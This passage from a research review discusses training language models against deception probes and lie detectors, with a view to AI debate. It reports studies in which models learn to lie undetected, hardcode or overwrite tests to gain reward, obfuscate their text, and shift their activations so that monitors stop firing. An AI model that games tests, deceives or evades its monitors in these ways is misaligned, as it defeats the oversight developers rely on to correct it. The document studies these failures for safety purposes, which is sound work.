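The KL penalty mattered most with a mediocre detector. At a detection rate of about 68%, around 90% of replies were undetected lies when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05, but lying fell towards zero as β increased. At 91%, β made much less difference, and with DPO it made no significant difference. The penalty helps here because the starting model was mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the largest models, because developers use weaker and weaker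 ones when training models to reason.

A preliminary variant penalized every flagged reply without an expert's review, which is closer to a probe penalty in debate. The results were similar when the detector caught 50% to 90% of lies, but at 95% one trained model lied much more often. At that rate, the detector also flagged more truthful replies, and these false alarms may have helped the reward model learn what triggers the detector.

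The deceptive models' lies usually scored below the cut-off, but many still scored well above honest replies. Lowering the cut-off after training could therefore have caught many of them, but with more false alarms. The study used one dataset, simulated reviewers and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so its 70% boundary may not apply elsewhere. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, limited exploration, a strong KL penalty towards a trusted honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

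### Disguised text and drifting activations

Cundy and Gleave measured detection by running replies through the original model, so the evasion they report comes from the wording of the replies. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for changes in the trained model's activations. Their model has to write a Python function and can see the test that will score it. Longer answers lose reward, so hardcoding the output that the test expects earns the most. The reward also includes a penalty from deception probes trained on examples unrelated to coding.

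*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a July 2026 review of research on training with model internals, gives a detailed account of the study. Training could lead to three outcomes:

- **An honest policy.** The model solves the problem.
- **An obfuscated policy.** The model still cheats, but its text gets a low probe score even when the original model reads it. Usually the text justifies the cheating.
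- **Obfuscated activations.** The model still cheats, and its internal representations have changed so that the probe no longer responds.

Researchers can tell the last two apart by running the same text through the original and trained models and comparing the scores.

Raising λ and β made honest policies substantially more likely in all four models. When both were high enough, the honest models passed the tests as often as models that never had an incentive to cheat. A larger λ increases the penalty for detected cheating. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model, which rarely hardcodes answers or writes elaborate excuses for doing so.

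General deception probes can become less accurate even when training doesn't penalise probe scores. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained models in this environment without a probe, the AUROC of these probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even for probes fitted after training. The models also endorsed hardcoding as acceptable more often, in 45–65% of responses, up from 10–40%. A new probe fitted specifically on hardcoding still detected it perfectly, so the activations still distinguished hardcoded answers from others, but no longer in the way they represented deception in general. Adding the probe penalty didn't increase this drift.

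### Can a penalty change activations after all?

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reached a different conclusion about the penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, with ten runs per condition. Most runs with a simple probe penalty still ended in cheating. The models first found ways of cheating that the probe already missed, and their activations shifted afterwards. By the end, the probe scored the same text about 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's.

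Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This screening prevented the shift in activations, but models still cheated in ways the probe missed. Since cheating could spread without a shift, the shift in the other runs probably came at least partly from the penalty. This is consistent with the proof about gradients, which rules out direct pressure on activations but not side effects of changing the text. The two studies also differ in their tasks and probes. Wong and colleagues used a small KL weight of 0.001, which may have left the model freer to change.

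Their results also show a limit to raising λ. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but came with slightly more drift, and at the strongest setting 40% of the runs ended up producing only wrong answers. In a debate, the judge's verdict could similarly become a minor part of the reward, and Alice would mainly learn how to get low probe scores.

A probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty. Simulated detectors with only 70% accuracy but random errors did as well as the real probe or better. Training can push a model toward the particular kinds of text that a real probe misses, but it can't exploit random errors. For debate, researchers should therefore count a probe's errors and also check whether they follow a pattern that Alice could learn.

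*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports much better results with a reward of the same form, a task score minus λ times a monitor's score. Under ordinary GRPO, 95.9% of a Qwen3-14B model's passing programs passed by cheating. With a penalty of ten times the monitor's score, this fell to 4.0%, and the monitor still had an AUROC of 0.993 on the trained model's answers. The monitor targeted cheating in code and was fitted on the same model's activations, so its task was narrower than a general deception probe's. *Drop the Act* (2026) used screening to reduce reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer. Its probe perfectly separated this reasoning from genuine reasoning throughout training.

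Another safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as that copy reads the trained model's text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reward a model for correcting its own false claims. Their full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model hallucinating less. The rest came from prompting it to correct claims that other probes had flagged. The AI company Goodfire reports that the probe remains usable as a monitor after training.

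In debate, a frozen copy would prevent drift in Alice's activations from lowering her score, because the score would depend only on her words. But the probe would measure how the original model represents her argument, which may not reflect what she has learned since. If she discovers during training that a certain kind of program fails, the probe may not flag her defence of one as a lie.

### Why keeping the probe for an audit may not protect it

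If a probe is used only for audits, debaters aren't rewarded for low scores, but the drift in *The Obfuscation Atlas* happened without such a reward. If training to win debates had a similar effect, Alice might come to represent a persuasive false claim as ordinary advocacy. A deception probe could then give her a low score even though she still knew the claim was false, and the auditors would approve a dishonest debater.

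Wehner and Fritz saw a related effect with toxicity, where new probes fitted after training were least accurate if the training hadn't used a probe. When a text classifier chose the preferred responses for DPO, the new probes had an AUROC of only 0.770. When probes chose the responses, new ones reached 0.926 with one probe and 0.992 with ten. These are single runs on a model with 1 billion parameters, but they too show that leaving a probe out of training doesn't guarantee its accuracy. Similarly, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training only on a model's outputs can still make its written reasoning look safe while it behaves badly.

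Training may degrade truth probes less. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion can be derived from given facts and rules. They rewarded the model for answering "derivable" without a proof, and in ten runs it came to give that answer to most puzzles where it was false. A truth probe fitted before training still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted, so with its original cut-off the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, matching the model's false answers.

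An auditor who looked only at the AUROC would think that this probe still worked, but with the old cut-off it would detect little bluffing. Before auditing a trained debater, researchers should therefore test the probe on that debater's arguments for both right and wrong answers to questions they can check, and choose a new cut-off if necessary.

### What may be different in debate

Debate would change several of the conditions that decided these experiments. How it would change them is a matter of inference.

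The KL penalty may be less useful in debate than in the coding experiments. There it discouraged long justifications because the starting model rarely wrote them, but a debate speech is almost entirely justification. A starting model would readily write a persuasive defence of the tree-building program if asked. If the rules assign sides, the starting model also defends false answers whenever it has to, so staying close to it wouldn't keep Alice honest. Researchers might first need to train a starting model that defends only what it believes.

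An opponent could help by reducing the reward for lies that the probe misses. In the earlier table, suppose Bob exposes the undetected lie and cuts Alice's share of the votes from 0.8 to 0.4. The lie's advantage then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the honest counterexample's rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The probe and the opponent would compensate for each other's misses, provided that Bob can find the flaw. He can't find it in an obfuscated argument, so Alice would keep the full benefit of evading the probe.

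Bob also changes during training. As he improves, Alice has to find new arguments, and these may look less and less like the ones used to fit the probe. Limiting exploration kept DPO models fairly honest, but this is harder when Bob keeps changing, because prepared pairs of arguments would soon be out of date. Researchers would have to collect new pairs from the debaters, which brings back some of the exploration. If Alice and Bob are the same model, a change in activations that hides her lies would probably hide his too.

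The reward for persuasion matters most when an honest argument can't win. The July 2026 review suggests that models are more likely to become honest when it is easy to find an honest answer that earns a high reward. Results from Wong and colleagues offer some support. All unmonitored runs on hard coding problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on easier problems. Alice can often find an honest argument that the judge accepts if she chooses her side, but she may not have one if the rules assign it. A probe penalty therefore makes sense only for answers that a debater chose.

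Besides the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to judge Python programs. Answering "correct" earned a reward b without any check, and answering "buggy" earned r if the model also gave an input that exposed the bug. Their rule is that the honest answer on a buggy program has the higher expected reward when pr is greater than b, where p is the probability that the model finds such an input. No run above this threshold ended in general bluffing, but when pr was three times b, two models rejected about half of the correct programs as buggy. Similarly, rewarding objections too much in a debate might stop false defences but produce more of the nitpicking critics that Kenton and colleagues found.

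### Frozen, refitted and held-back probes

If training might break a probe, researchers could regularly refit it on the model's current activations. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, expects refitting to make the penalty more effective but worries about it more than about a frozen probe. A model that evades a frozen probe may still have representations that a new probe can read. With repeated refitting, the model can score low only if its representations are hard for any probe to read, so training could eventually make every new probe fail.

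A commenter on Nanda's post disagreed, suggesting that if a refitted linear probe can still read a model's activations after they have shifted once, the same may be true after later shifts. The evidence doesn't settle this. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, regularly refitting the probe made little difference to how often models ended up honest.

Researchers could also train against one probe and keep a second, fitted on different data or a different layer, for the final check. The more errors the two probes share, the less useful that check is. Wong and colleagues tested for shared errors using language models that graded text. When a model learned to get past one grader, that grader's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three others not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Probes may differ from each other more than these graders do, but researchers should measure that before relying on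 a second probe.

Even if a probe has different blind spots, using it to reject models favors those that fool it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that this effect is much weaker than that of training against the probe. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model pass. Training on the test would probably teach misaligned models to pass it, so the chance that the result is aligned would stay at 10%. If developers instead discard every model that fails and try another method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 would pass.

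This calculation treats every attempt as independent. A commenter objected that alignment methods may mostly succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the methods work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance of being aligned, because a failure followed by a pass is equally likely whether the methods work or not. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1%.

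Debaters trained with the same starting model, judge and reward would probably share many faults, so the number of failed audits is important evidence about the one that finally passes. Developers who adjust λ, β or the training questions after each audit until the held-back probe gives a good result are also optimising against that probe, though far more slowly than gradient descent would. MacDermott accepts that real validation works partly like this, and that a weak test can't make up for poor methods. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

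### The dispute over training on detectors

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, wants developers to train only on a model's final output and never on the tools they use to learn how the model produced it. He worries that such training teaches a model to defeat the tools when its developers most need them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Several studies have since shown that models can learn to evade activation monitors when the reward directly favours evasion.

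Nanda replies that all training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that developers already train on outputs but still treat them as useful evidence. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify using a model's internals. A debate judge has difficulty assessing a debater's reasons from its arguments alone, because a sincere argument and an insincere one can use the same words.

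In the discussion of Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen objected that the important thing is to have a detector that training hasn't touched. Developers who train on outputs can still check a model's written reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still check its activations. After training on activations, they may have nothing left to check. He also expected companies to use any method that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda answered that "model internals" covers many tools, and that breaking a linear probe might leave other tools intact.

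Many participants would train on some measures and keep others out of training. *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already overlap with measures of alignment, so the two groups can't be cleanly separated. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) favours using some of these measures in training but suggests better responses to detected misbehaviour than a simple penalty. For example, a model could describe what went wrong, and developers could turn the description into a general principle and train on that. If a debater were caught denying a fact it knows, developers would teach it not to deny facts it knows, instead of only making that particular speech less likely.

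The two sides also disagree about how much auditing ability would be lost by training on probes. Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector and considers it unsettled whether interpretability is useful for auditing at all. If he is right, training on today's probes would lose less than critics fear. But in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the models trained with GRPO became honest only when the detector caught most of the lies, so a probe too unreliable for an audit is also a poor training signal.
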